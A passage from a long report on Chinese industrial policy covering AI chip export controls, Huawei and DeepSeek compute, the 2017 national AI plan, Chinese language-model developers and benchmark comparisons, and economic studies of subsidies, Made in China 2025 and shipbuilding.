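*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, goes further, claiming that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That roughly fits Epoch AI's estimate of a nearly 200-fold gap in 2026 when only chips with Chinese HBM are counted, but not the gap of about 25-fold for Huawei's total output.

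#### What DeepSeek does with Ascend chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are better suited to running finished models for users, known as inference, than to training them. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, so weak software or unreliable connections can ruin it. Inference is less vulnerable to these problems.

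In December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial traffic. Over two hours, requests averaged 98,000 tokens (pieces of words), the first word of an answer typically arrived in 277 milliseconds, and the rest followed at about 138 tokens a second. These speeds are good for users, although the system had already processed and saved most of the input.

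Price helps explain why Huawei's 950DT is more competitive for inference than for training. Generating an answer depends more on memory bandwidth than on computing speed. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides more than three times as much computing speed per dollar.

#### Horinger and Colossus 2

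The shortage of chips also affects what China can build with its plentiful electricity. Huawei has one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (November 2026) estimated its capacity in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs and used the amount of heat the units could remove to work out how much power the computers could use. They then estimated which chips Huawei had available when each building opened.

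Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together they are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a wide 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The paper projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

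Comparing single sites exaggerates or understates the national gap, depending on how each country spreads its chips. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that may match or slightly exceed Horinger, but none near the size of Colossus 2. China has plenty of buildings and electricity but lacks the chips to fill them, so the two countries are much closer in power capacity. China will have over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds at the end of 2026 and the United States will have 56, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026).

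Chinese AI companies also get compute from sources other than Huawei. They own Nvidia chips bought legally in earlier years, and they have smuggled chips and rented others abroad. Parekh (2026), in *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead*, names smuggled and rented chips as two of the main reasons Chinese AI companies had stayed close to the American leaders. The November rule could therefore make Huawei's production matter more than it has so far.

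### Did the controls slow China or help its planners?

The case that the controls slowed China is strongest for advanced processors. In October 2020 Huawei launched a phone with a 5 nm chip from TSMC. Six years later, SMIC's best mass-produced process has not clearly passed that generation, while TSMC has advanced by more than one generation. Without the rules, Huawei could have ordered AI chips from TSMC and HBM from South Korea, and SMIC could have bought EUV machines. Epoch AI concludes that the controls made competition "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei. Smuggling and stockpiles have reduced the effect so far, so well-enforced controls would probably slow China more than the controls did through 2026.

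Other writers argue that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers. The Huajing factory stood largely empty in the 1990s, and according to the 2014 guidelines, companies were developing products nobody had asked for. By contrast, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, September 2026) reports that Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. China accounts for 90.8 percent of SMIC's revenue, up from about 60 percent in 2019.

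Nvidia's software became good partly because its customers included demanding AI companies that kept finding faults in it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, had few such users while Chinese developers could buy Nvidia chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* described Chinese chips beginning to run popular models in 2025. DeepSeek now writes and publishes code for Huawei's Ascend chips, and other developers can build on it. Government planners could not easily have ordered this work, because it needs engineers who depend on the result.

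Full order books are weaker evidence than they look, though. The AI boom has filled chip factories in many countries, and most of SMIC's products are types that Chinese customers can still buy abroad. Subsidies and procurement rules push buyers toward Chinese chips, and Beijing has closed off part of the market itself. In 2025, after the United States allowed H20 sales to resume, Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

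The policy of self-reliance was already in the 2006 science programme and Made in China 2025, but the controls led more companies to adopt it. They also shifted official attention to problems that the state can solve quickly. Kendra Schaefer writes in the DigiChina forum that better chipmaking is now an engineering problem that more state effort can hardly speed up, so the government is trying to waste less of the hardware it has. One way is to move organisations from their own small data centres to large cloud services, which share chips more efficiently. Many Chinese state-owned companies and government agencies have kept their computing on their own premises, so cloud use is about 28 percent in China, against roughly 60 percent in the United States, according to figures she cites.

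The controls have slowed some parts of China's chip industry and helped others. Where only one foreign company can make a product, as with EUV machines, Chinese demand has not produced a substitute in seven years. The controls helped Chinese products that were usable but less popular than their foreign rivals, such as etching machines and the software for running AI models, by giving them users who then helped to improve them. For AI compute, the slowing has so far been much the larger effect, since China still has a gap of 25 to one to close.

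Epoch AI finds that Chinese AI developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, and DeepSeek's new software supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as Huawei's. This suggests that the switch to domestic chips could still be reversed, although observers cited in Ma's article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times consider it irreversible whatever Washington does. CFR estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Imports on that scale would help Chinese AI companies but take customers away from Huawei. Beijing faced the same choice between AI companies and chipmakers on a smaller scale with the H20, and it protected the chipmakers.

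## AI from the 2017 national plan to the open models of 2026

On 20 July 2017, nine months before the ZTE ban, the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which runs to 2030. At that time, AI mostly meant programs that did one job each, such as matching faces or turning speech into text. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, were not yet on the market, and most of the Chinese companies now known for them did not yet exist.

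### The plan and its dated goals

The plan has three steps, shown here as they appear in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| By | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall level in step with the world's most advanced | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
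| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications; China the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The State Council put the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge of the 2017 plan and told officials to rely mostly on money they already had. It made "market-dominant" one of the plan's four principles, which meant that companies would choose the technical route.

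*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces the money to government venture capital funds. The government had run such funds since 2005, and officials set up an average of 238 new ones a year between 2013 and 2018. The 2017 plan directed these funds toward AI. Private venture capital was concentrated on the coast, so the state's funds also brought AI investment to inland provinces.

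China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, ahead of the American share of 38 percent. The plan can explain only part of this rise, because it came out more than halfway through 2017. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) points out that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

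By official figures, the industry easily beat its size targets. China's industry minister put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the goal for 2025 and already above the goal for 2030. China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) attributes the estimate to a research institute under the same ministry, which found that the industry grew 40 percent in a year. The comparison with the 2017 targets is rough, because officials may now count more kinds of business as AI. The figure is also weak evidence on the technical goals, because an industry can be large without being technically advanced.

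The technical goals had a more mixed result. By 2020 Chinese companies were at or near the front in face and speech recognition, but they had nothing to match GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced that May. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, had made a bolder forecast that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030 (quoted in Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2025, *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited*). In general-purpose models, China did not catch up by 2020 or overtake the United States by 2025.

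China met the 2025 goal of leading in "some" technologies, but the vague wording made that goal easy to meet. The State Council had also wanted AI to be the main force behind industrial upgrading by then. At the end of 2025, a little over 30 percent of larger manufacturers used AI, which is fast adoption but falls short of that goal.

### The national team and the pilot zones

In November 2017 the science ministry chose four private companies to build "open innovation platforms", each in one field, and added a fifth in 2018. People soon called the companies the national AI team. DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) describes what each company received access to.

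| Company | Field | What officials opened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Self-driving cars | Places to test vehicles |
| Alibaba | City management | City infrastructure |
| Tencent | Medical imaging | Public medical data |
| iFlytek | Speech and language | The court system |
| SenseTime | Computer vision | Surveillance systems |

In return, the companies had to share data, software and tools with smaller firms and send the ministry a yearly report. By August 2019 the team had 15 members. China Daily's *Top 10 open innovation platforms for next generation AI* (2019) lists additions including Huawei for basic software and hardware, Xiaomi for smart-home products and JD.com for supply chains.

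The DigiChina article argues that companies would probably have built such platforms without the ministry, because leading AI companies in other countries were doing so. That seems right for the software, but a company could not have given itself access to the courts or hospital records. Access to public bodies was therefore probably the more valuable part of the arrangement.

The ministry also set up local pilot zones in places that already had an AI industry. Each zone got money and favourable local rules, and was expected in return to find uses of AI that helped the area. CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020) lists the first 11. Officials cited Hefei for intelligent speech, Tianjin for computing capacity, and Deqing, a county near Hangzhou, for self-driving cars and smart farming. The ministry wanted about 20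 zones by 2023 and had 17 by December 2021, according to Xinhua's *17 AI pilot zones built in China* (2021).

Both the team and the zones favored applications. The ministry matched companies and cities with uses such as traffic, diagnosis and court files. It asked none of the 15 companies to build a general language model, though iFlytek's assignment came closest.

### Police contracts and facial recognition

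The Chinese state's role in AI is best documented in facial recognition. A program learns to match faces from many pictures of the same people at different angles, which police street cameras produce in enormous numbers. A company that won a police contract therefore got training data as well as money, and it could use the data, or the program trained on it, in products for shops or offices. But a contract could also hurt the company's commercial business by keeping its engineers busy with police work.

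In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) set out to measure which effect was larger. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, then searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 that involved at least one of these firms. To count new products, they used the industry ministry's register, where Chinese companies must record new software and major upgrades. They then trained a program to classify the products as commercial, government or general.

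Simply comparing firms that had contracts with firms that had none would have been misleading, since police departments probably choose better firms. The economists instead compared firms that had all won a first contract with a public security agency. They called a contract "data-rich" if the agency's area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median when it awarded the contract, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. Of the firms in the comparison, 387 started with a data-rich contract and 532 with a data-scarce one. The estimate has this form:

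effect of extra data = (change in output after a data-rich contract) − (change in output after a data-scarce contract)

Three years after their first contract, firms with data-scarce contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial products than expected from their earlier level and the general trend, and firms with data-rich contracts about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products equals 20.2 percent of the firms' commercial output before the contract. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more government products, so the firms made this commercial gain while doing more work for the police.

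The main worry is that the data-rich contracts went to firms that were already stronger. Those firms were older and had more capital, averaging $35 million against $20 million for the other group. But the two groups' output had followed similar paths before the contracts, and the result barely changed when the economists accounted for firms' age, funding and earlier output. It also held when they counted only major releases, or only video software, which needs the most data. The sorting program is a weaker point, since it identified the intended customer correctly only about 72 percent of the time. The study also counts products without measuring whether they made a profit.

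This is good evidence that government data helped these firms' commercial work, but weaker evidence for the 2017 plan. The contracts in the study begin in 2013, four years before the plan, and police bought the software to watch people. In the companion paper *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local unrest led officials to buy more facial recognition, and that these purchases suppressed unrest. A commercial industry grew largely as a by-product of this demand, and counts of software releases don't measure the harm to people under surveillance.

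By the early 2020s, SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk dominated the world market for facial recognition. Singer and Sheehan argue that this success led many in the Party to believe that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI.

### Why language models came from elsewhere

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. Much of that text is on the public web, so the police had no special data to offer. The developer also has to pay for thousands of chips in one place for months before it has a product to show customers. Provincial funds and city projects were poorly suited to such a risky investment because they spread money over many places and were aimed at local uses.

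China's leaders did not see the need for one either. According to Singer and Sheehan, the leaders then thought of AI in terms of particular uses, such as surveillance and factory automation, and did not foresee what generative models could do. From 2020 to 2022 they were also disciplining technology companies. Regulators stopped the stock listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute and then fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, at the end of this campaign, and showed that China had fallen behind.

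The 2017 plan did cover language. It calls for computing models with natural language understanding at their core and for breakthroughs in unsupervised learning, the family of methods that includes next-word prediction. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory, announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) as GPT-3. It never became a widely used product, but Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the work, also helped found Zhipu.

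Analysts disagree about whether the Chinese state wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese policymakers want a useful general-purpose technology and are not trying to reach AGI. A Jamestown Foundation analysis (2025) traces AGI through official documents from the 2017 plan onward and concludes that it became an explicit goal. Both can be partly right, since a long plan can include many research aims. For the years before ChatGPT, the choice of national-team projects is better evidence of priorities than a phrase about future research, and those projects support Chan's view.

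### Four developers and their money

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used computers to trade Chinese shares and had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the American export controls of 2022. Liang Wenfeng, a Zhejiang University graduate who had co-founded the fund, started DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with High-Flyer's money and took no outside venture capital before the release of R1. Without investors waiting for revenue, he could hire young researchers and give the models away.

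Alibaba funded its Qwen models with money from its shopping and cloud businesses. Chan reports that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. By comparison, Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alibaba has a commercial reason to publish many of its models, because developers who build on Qwen may rent Alibaba's servers to run the models.

Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, followed the usual path of a start-up. Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua and at Carnegie Mellon in the United States, founded it in 2023 and raised money from private investors. Alibaba became the largest investor and disclosed that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36 percent of the company.

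Zhipu had the closest ties to the state. It came out of a Tsinghua laboratory in 2019, and public bodies were important customers. Alibaba and Tencent invested early, and funds belonging to Hangzhou and other cities added more money in 2025. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas on 8 January 2026, becoming the world's first listed company devoted to large AI models, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Value Added in Digital Economy Exceeds 2.4 Trillion Yuan in 2025*.

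#### Doing more with fewer chips

All four companies had fewer good chips than their American rivals, and Chan says this made efficiency much more central to their research. One method is the "mixture of experts", in which the developer divides much of the model into many small parts and the model uses only a few of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, or about 6 percent, for each piece of text, which greatly reduces the calculation needed.

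DeepSeek also developed a sparse form of attention, the step in which a model relates each word to earlier ones. In the sparse form, the model relates each word to only some of the earlier ones, which saves the most computation when the text is long. Zhipu adopted the same approach. Moonshot released a version of Kimi that stores its parameters in 4 bits each. Models commonly use 16 bits, so this cuts the memory needed to store the parameters by about three quarters, but it may reduce accuracy.

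These savings are real, but people have exaggerated them. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.6 million. It multiplied 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and stated that it had left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the chips.

Some of the progress came from copying other models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models on a large scale. Chan takes the accusations seriously but doubts that distillation explains most of the progress. He argues that it can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise the Chinese companies' published methods as new.

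#### What the state supplied

The state probably contributed most by educating researchers. Chan notes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Most of them studied at state universities for at least part of their education. Cheap power, state funds and government purchases also helped, and American Affairs also lists "compute vouchers", which help companies pay for computing.

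Regulators were also willing to relax their rules. They proposed very strict ones for generative AI in April 2023 and softened them by July, after companies and scholars objected. Angela Zhang of the University of Southern California, writing in the DigiChina forum, compares this leniency to the permissive rules under which China's internet companies first grew. Censorship had also kept most of those companies' Western competitors out of the Chinese market.

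The state did not supply DeepSeek's or Moonshot's starting capital or choose their technical methods, and it could not supply enough advanced chips. The companies also decided for themselves whether to publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that anyone can then download and run. "Open-source and open" was another of the 2017 plan's four principles, yet Baidu, one of the first members of the national team, long kept its main language models closed. Baidu later changed course and released some of them, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes. By then DeepSeek and Alibaba had shown how many users a free model could attract, and this probably influenced Baidu more than the plan's eight-year-old principle.

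### Where Chinese models stand in December 2026

Chinese models are the best of those that anyone can download, but they trail the best American models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on 3 December on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026) reports that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and claimed that it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Alibaba kept the model's weights closed, as it had with earlier Max models.

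Artificial Analysis ranks open and closed models together on another index. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, so no Chinese model ranked higher than fourth.

How far behind that leaves China depends on the measure, so different estimates can describe the same models. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a Global Times article by Qi (2026), cites a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index. In April, Chan put Chinese models "several months or more" behind.

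#### Scores

How much a small percentage gap between two models matters depends on the test. If the best model answers 95 percent of questions correctly and another scores 2.7 percent less, or about 92.4 percent, the second makes about 50 percent more mistakes, which could matter a great deal to a hospital or a bank. On a rating scale based on people's votes between two answers, 1,500 points against 1,460 is also a gap of 2.7 percent, but people prefer the stronger model about 56 percent of the time, a difference most users would hardly notice.

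Scores also depend on what developers choose to teach their models. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent.

#### Months

Analysts measure the gap in months by finding when an American model first reached the score that a Chinese model has now. This avoids having to interpret percentages, but if progress speeds up, the difference in ability can grow even while the gap stays at six months. The method also compares only models that the public can test, and the leading American companies have stronger ones that they have not released.

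#### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent of the projects. Two other leading American models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on about 21 percent.

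Small differences in accuracy between models matter more on long projects, because one bad step can spoil the whole result. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes about 67 percent of 20-step projects without an error, while a model that is right 95 percent of the time finishes only about 36 percent. A Chinese model could therefore score within a few points of the leader on short questions and still complete far less paid work.

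China does best on measures of popularity. Chan reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service. But people often choose Chinese models because they are free and good enough, and American companies still earn far more from their own models.

### Did planning produce Chinese AI?

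Facial recognition offers the best support for the claim that planning produced Chinese AI, since state agencies gave the firms customers, data and later official backing. But most of this help came through police purchasing that began years before the AI plan. Zhipu is a weaker case. It had a university laboratory, public customers and city investors, but private companies also funded its growth. DeepSeek hardly fits the claim, because a stock-trading fund built its language model, China's best known, and no ministry would have planned for that.

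The years before 2023 give some support to the opposite claim, that Chinese AI succeeded despite planning. Officials backed other kinds of AI and punished the technology companies best able to pay for large models. But the claim doesn't explain where DeepSeek and Moonshot found their staff, the protected home market, or the softened rules of 2023. Planning helped every company described here if the term includes those factors, but the 2017 plan and its projects alone neither helped nor hurt language models much.

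The narrower meaning is more useful for judging the next plan, because China would have had universities and power stations without an AI strategy. By that standard, the State Council guessed wrong in 2017 about which kind of AI would matter most. The mistake did less harm than backing the chipmaker Huajing had in the 1990s, because this time officials had let companies choose their technical approach. Liang and Yang could therefore try something outside the ministry's projects, and officials began accommodating them within a few months of ChatGPT's release.

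## What studies have found about effects and costs

YMTC succeeded and Wuhan Hongxin failed, but neither case shows whether Chinese industrial policy usually works. Economists have studied the records of thousands of companies to find out. Their main difficulty is that planners don't choose industries at random. Planners may pick industries that were about to grow anyway, in which case growth after selection is weak evidence that the policy worked.

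### The selection problem

Suppose officials chose a group of battery makers for support in 2015. The growth figures below are invented.

| Growth in sales | 2010–15 | 2015–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen firms | 30% | 50% |
| Similar firms that officials did not choose | 20% | 40% |

The chosen firms grew by 50 percent, while similar firms without help grew by 40 percent. The policy might explain the 10-point difference, but the chosen firms had also grown 10 points faster before they were selected. If that lead would have continued without help, the policy did not increase their growth.

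The facial-recognition study used this kind of comparison, called difference-in-differences. It works only if both groups would have followed parallel paths without the policy, so economists check whether their paths were parallel beforehand. The comparison can also understate a policy's benefits. If officials rescue firms in trouble, those firms may do badly afterwards even though the money helped. But if subsidised firms take customers from the comparison group, the policy looks better than it was for the country.

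*Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) describes two studies of Innofund, a government fund for small technology firms, that used different comparison groups and reached different results. Guo, Guo and Jiang matched firms that had grants with firms that looked similar in industrial data, and found that the grants increased patents, exports and sales of new products. Wang, Li and Furman used the fund's internal records to compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off for a grant, and found no gain in survival, patents or venture funding. Firms on either side of the cut-off should be alike even in ways not recorded in public data, so part of the gain in the first study may have come from the fund choosing better firms. Grants may also help strong applicants more than borderline ones.

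### What industrial policy costs

*Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022) estimated that China spent at least 1.71 trillion yuan, or 1.73 percent of GDP, on industrial policy in 2019. The estimate includes support aimed at particular firms or sectors and excludes roads, schools and farm subsidies. The US State Department funded the study, and the three researchers work with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank.

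| Kind of support | Share of GDP, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Cheap credit, mainly for state-owned firms | 0.52% |
| Direct subsidies | 0.38% |
| Tax breaks not tied to research | 0.38% |
| Cheap land, late payment of suppliers and debt swaps | 0.25% |
| Tax breaks for research | 0.07% |
| Government money for company research | 0.07% |
| State investment funds | 0.07% |

DiPippo and colleagues did not measure the items in the fourth row for other countries. Without those items, China's figure is 1.48 percent, compared with 0.67 percent for South Korea, which came second, and 0.39 percent for the United States. Where the data were doubtful, the researchers mostly made choices that lowered China's figure or raised the others, so China's first place is more certain than its exact total.

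One estimate of China's direct subsidies is based on company accounts because China does not publish a total. It applies the ratio of subsidies to sales at listed state-owned firms to all state-owned firms. The same method could not be used for private firms, because the government does not publish their total revenue. The estimate therefore leaves out unlisted private companies, such as Huawei.

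The credit figure could be too high as a measure of industrial policy. State-owned firms paid about 1.4 percentage points less interest on bonds than private firms and 0.5 points less on bank loans, and DiPippo and colleagues multiplied these gaps by the state-owned firms' debts. But any state-owned firm, even a hotel, can borrow at lower rates if lenders expect the government to rescue it. DiPippo and colleagues concede that this advantage is not industrial policy under a narrow definition, and use it because banks do not publish better data.

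Other assumptions change the total a great deal. Guidance funds were raising about 700 billion yuan a year. The state gets shares for this money, so DiPippo and colleagues counted only an assumed overpayment of 10 percent, or 70 billion yuan. Counting the full 700 billion would raise the total to about 2.4 percent of GDP. State-owned firms also owed their suppliers a net total of more than 7 trillion yuan. The study values this free credit at 38 billion yuan a year, but borrowing the same amount at average bank rates would have cost 430 billion. Kennedy later changed some of the assumptions and told The Wire China that the total could be 4.9 percent of GDP, or about $700 billion.

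In *Industrial Policy in China*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimate that China's support for favoured sectors is worth about 4 percent of GDP a year. They used listed firms' accounts and the land registry to add up cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land. Cash subsidies made up about half of the total. Their figure is higher than the CSIS team's mainly because they used listed firms to estimate support for private and state-owned firms across the economy, while the CSIS team left out most private firms. The IMF estimate therefore covers many more firms, but it assumes that unlisted firms receive support at similar rates to listed ones.

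Both estimates omit public procurement, which DiPippo and colleagues think may be the largest missing item, and the protection firms get when the state keeps out foreign rivals. The IMF's four categories also leave out guidance funds. The 2019 figures may also be out of date. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026) reports that state intervention has since spread to more stages of production, from raw inputs to services.

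Most of the money in a subsidy passes from taxpayers, savers or suppliers to firms, so a subsidy of 4 percent of GDP does not make the country 4 percent poorer. The country loses when the money is spent on something worth less than it cost. Garcia-Macia and colleagues used a model of the economy to estimate this loss, and found that industrial policy, including trade and regulatory barriers, had lowered China's total factor productivity by about 1.2 percent. Total factor productivity is the output an economy or a firm gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials. It falls when, for example, cheap loans lead a favoured factory to buy machines that another firm would have used better. This kind of model leaves out the value of skills that may prove useful in ten years, and of security against a foreign embargo.

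### Did subsidies make firms more productive?

Since 2007, companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges have had to report the direct subsidies they receive. Branstetter and colleagues classified about 500,000 of these entries by purpose, using a language program and research assistants who corrected its output. Total reported subsidies rose from $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018.

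Size mattered much more than productivity in deciding which firms got subsidies. A firm whose assets grew by 10 percent received about 8 percent more in subsidies the next year, while a firm whose productivity rose by 10 percent received about 0.4 percent less. The subsidies did not seem to make firms more productive afterwards. Doubling a firm's subsidies for three years in a row was associated with about 2 percent lower productivity at the end, and subsidies for research or new equipment had no clear effect on productivity. Doubling a firm's subsidies was also associated with about 0.3 percent more staff, but most of that increase disappeared within a year. The economists suspect that some firms hired people to qualify for the money.

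The stated purpose may have made so little difference partly because firms did not take it seriously. In interviews in three eastern cities, consultants and managers told the economists that firms hire agents to find and apply for subsidies, usually for a percentage of the money. Managers may barely know what a programme was for. A firm can also use a research subsidy for research it had already planned, and spend its own money on something else.

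Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive. They compare each firm with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between firms but not temporary ones. If a mayor subsidizes a factory because its orders have fallen, the subsidy and the fall in productivity will appear together even though the subsidy did not cause the fall. They also measure output by sales, adjusted for industry-wide prices, so a firm that cuts its prices more than its rivals looks less productive than it is.

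Other research has found better results from subsidies when the aim is innovation. *Picking Winners in China*, which also matched subsidised firms with similar ones, found that subsidies promoted innovation in higher-technology industries while reducing firms' economic performance. It did not find that the innovation benefited society enough to make up for the lost efficiency.

### Made in China 2025

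The government never published a list of the firms that Made in China 2025 supported. Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, therefore searched the annual reports of listed firms for the programme's name. They treated a manufacturer as part of the programme from the year its report first mentioned the programme. Their main comparison, covering 2011 to 2018, includes 1,657 manufacturers, 718 of which mentioned the programme.

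| Outcome | Estimated effect | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for innovation | Up about 20% | Yes |
| All subsidies | Down about 10% | No |
| Research spending as a share of sales | Up 0.45 percentage points | Yes |
| Total factor productivity | Up about 1% | No |
| Sales per worker | Down about 3% | No |
| Profit margin | Up about 3 percentage points | No |

The increase in research spending is fairly large compared with the average firm's research spending, which was 3.9 percent of sales. But some of the increase may only reflect changes in accounting. Chen and colleagues, whose work Branstetter and Ren's team reviewed, found that firms had relabelled other expenses as research to qualify for a separate Chinese tax break.

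The results do not rule out an effect on productivity. They are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percent to a gain of about 5 percent, and a lasting 5 percent gain would be valuable. Four years may also be too short for new products to reach the market, although the main findings did not change when Branstetter and Li extended the data to 2021.

The patent results illustrate the selection problem. Firms in the programme were already increasing their patents faster than other firms before they joined. When applicants sought some of the programme's money in 2016, the industry ministry asked them for evidence of their technical level, including their intellectual property. In a simple before-and-after comparison, a trend that had helped firms get into the programme would have looked like an effect of it. SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre, notes in its summary of the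 later published version that the firms were also ahead in productivity and subsidies before they joined.

Branstetter and Li may have missed some benefits because of how they identified firms. Some companies may mention a fashionable programme without getting anything from it, while others may get support without mentioning it. Both errors make the two groups more alike and push the estimates toward zero. When the economists instead counted every firm in a targeted industry, the productivity results were similar, but the increase in innovation subsidies was no longer clear.

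### Shipbuilding

In the mid-2000s the government set out to make China the world's largest shipbuilder. Economists can't easily find shipyards unaffected by the policy to use as a comparison, because shipyards everywhere compete for the same orders. Figures for most of the subsidies were also unavailable, so Kalouptsidi inferred them from how shipyards behaved. For example, if a yard keeps accepting $40 million for ships that should cost it $45 million to build, a subsidy is probably covering the difference.

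Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2019) built on this method in *China's Industrial Policy*. They modelled how firms decide whether to open, expand or close a shipyard and whether to take orders, then simulated the industry without government support. They estimated that support between 2006 and 2013 more than doubled the number of new yards, raised investment by 140 percent and raised China's world market share by more than 40 percent. About 70 percent of the extra output came from orders that yards in other countries would have won.

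The policy was very successful at raising China's market share. But Branstetter and colleagues summarise the same study as finding little increase in long-term profits or innovation, few benefits for other Chinese industries, and costs greater than the gains. Subsidies for opening new yards did the most harm because they attracted small, inefficient firms. Subsidies for production and investment worked better because efficient yards could make more use of them. The government also spent heavily during a boom, when yards were already busy and expansion was expensive, and many yards stood idle after the market fell. These results depend on how accurately the model estimates what firms would have done without the policy, which nobody can observe.

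### Private investors and government money

Guidance funds are supposed to attract private money and professional managers. Existing partnerships do not show whether investors like working with the government, because those who dislike it may have stayed away. *Investing with the Government*, by Colonnelli, Li and Liu, avoids this problem with an experiment.

The economists worked with a leading information company for China's venture capital and private equity industry. Fund managers rated invented profiles of possible investors, and investors rated invented profiles of fund managers. The economists randomly varied details in the profiles, including whether the possible partner had government ties. Participants knew the profiles were invented, but the economists would use their ratings to recommend real partners, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly. Together the participants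 managed nearly $1 trillion.

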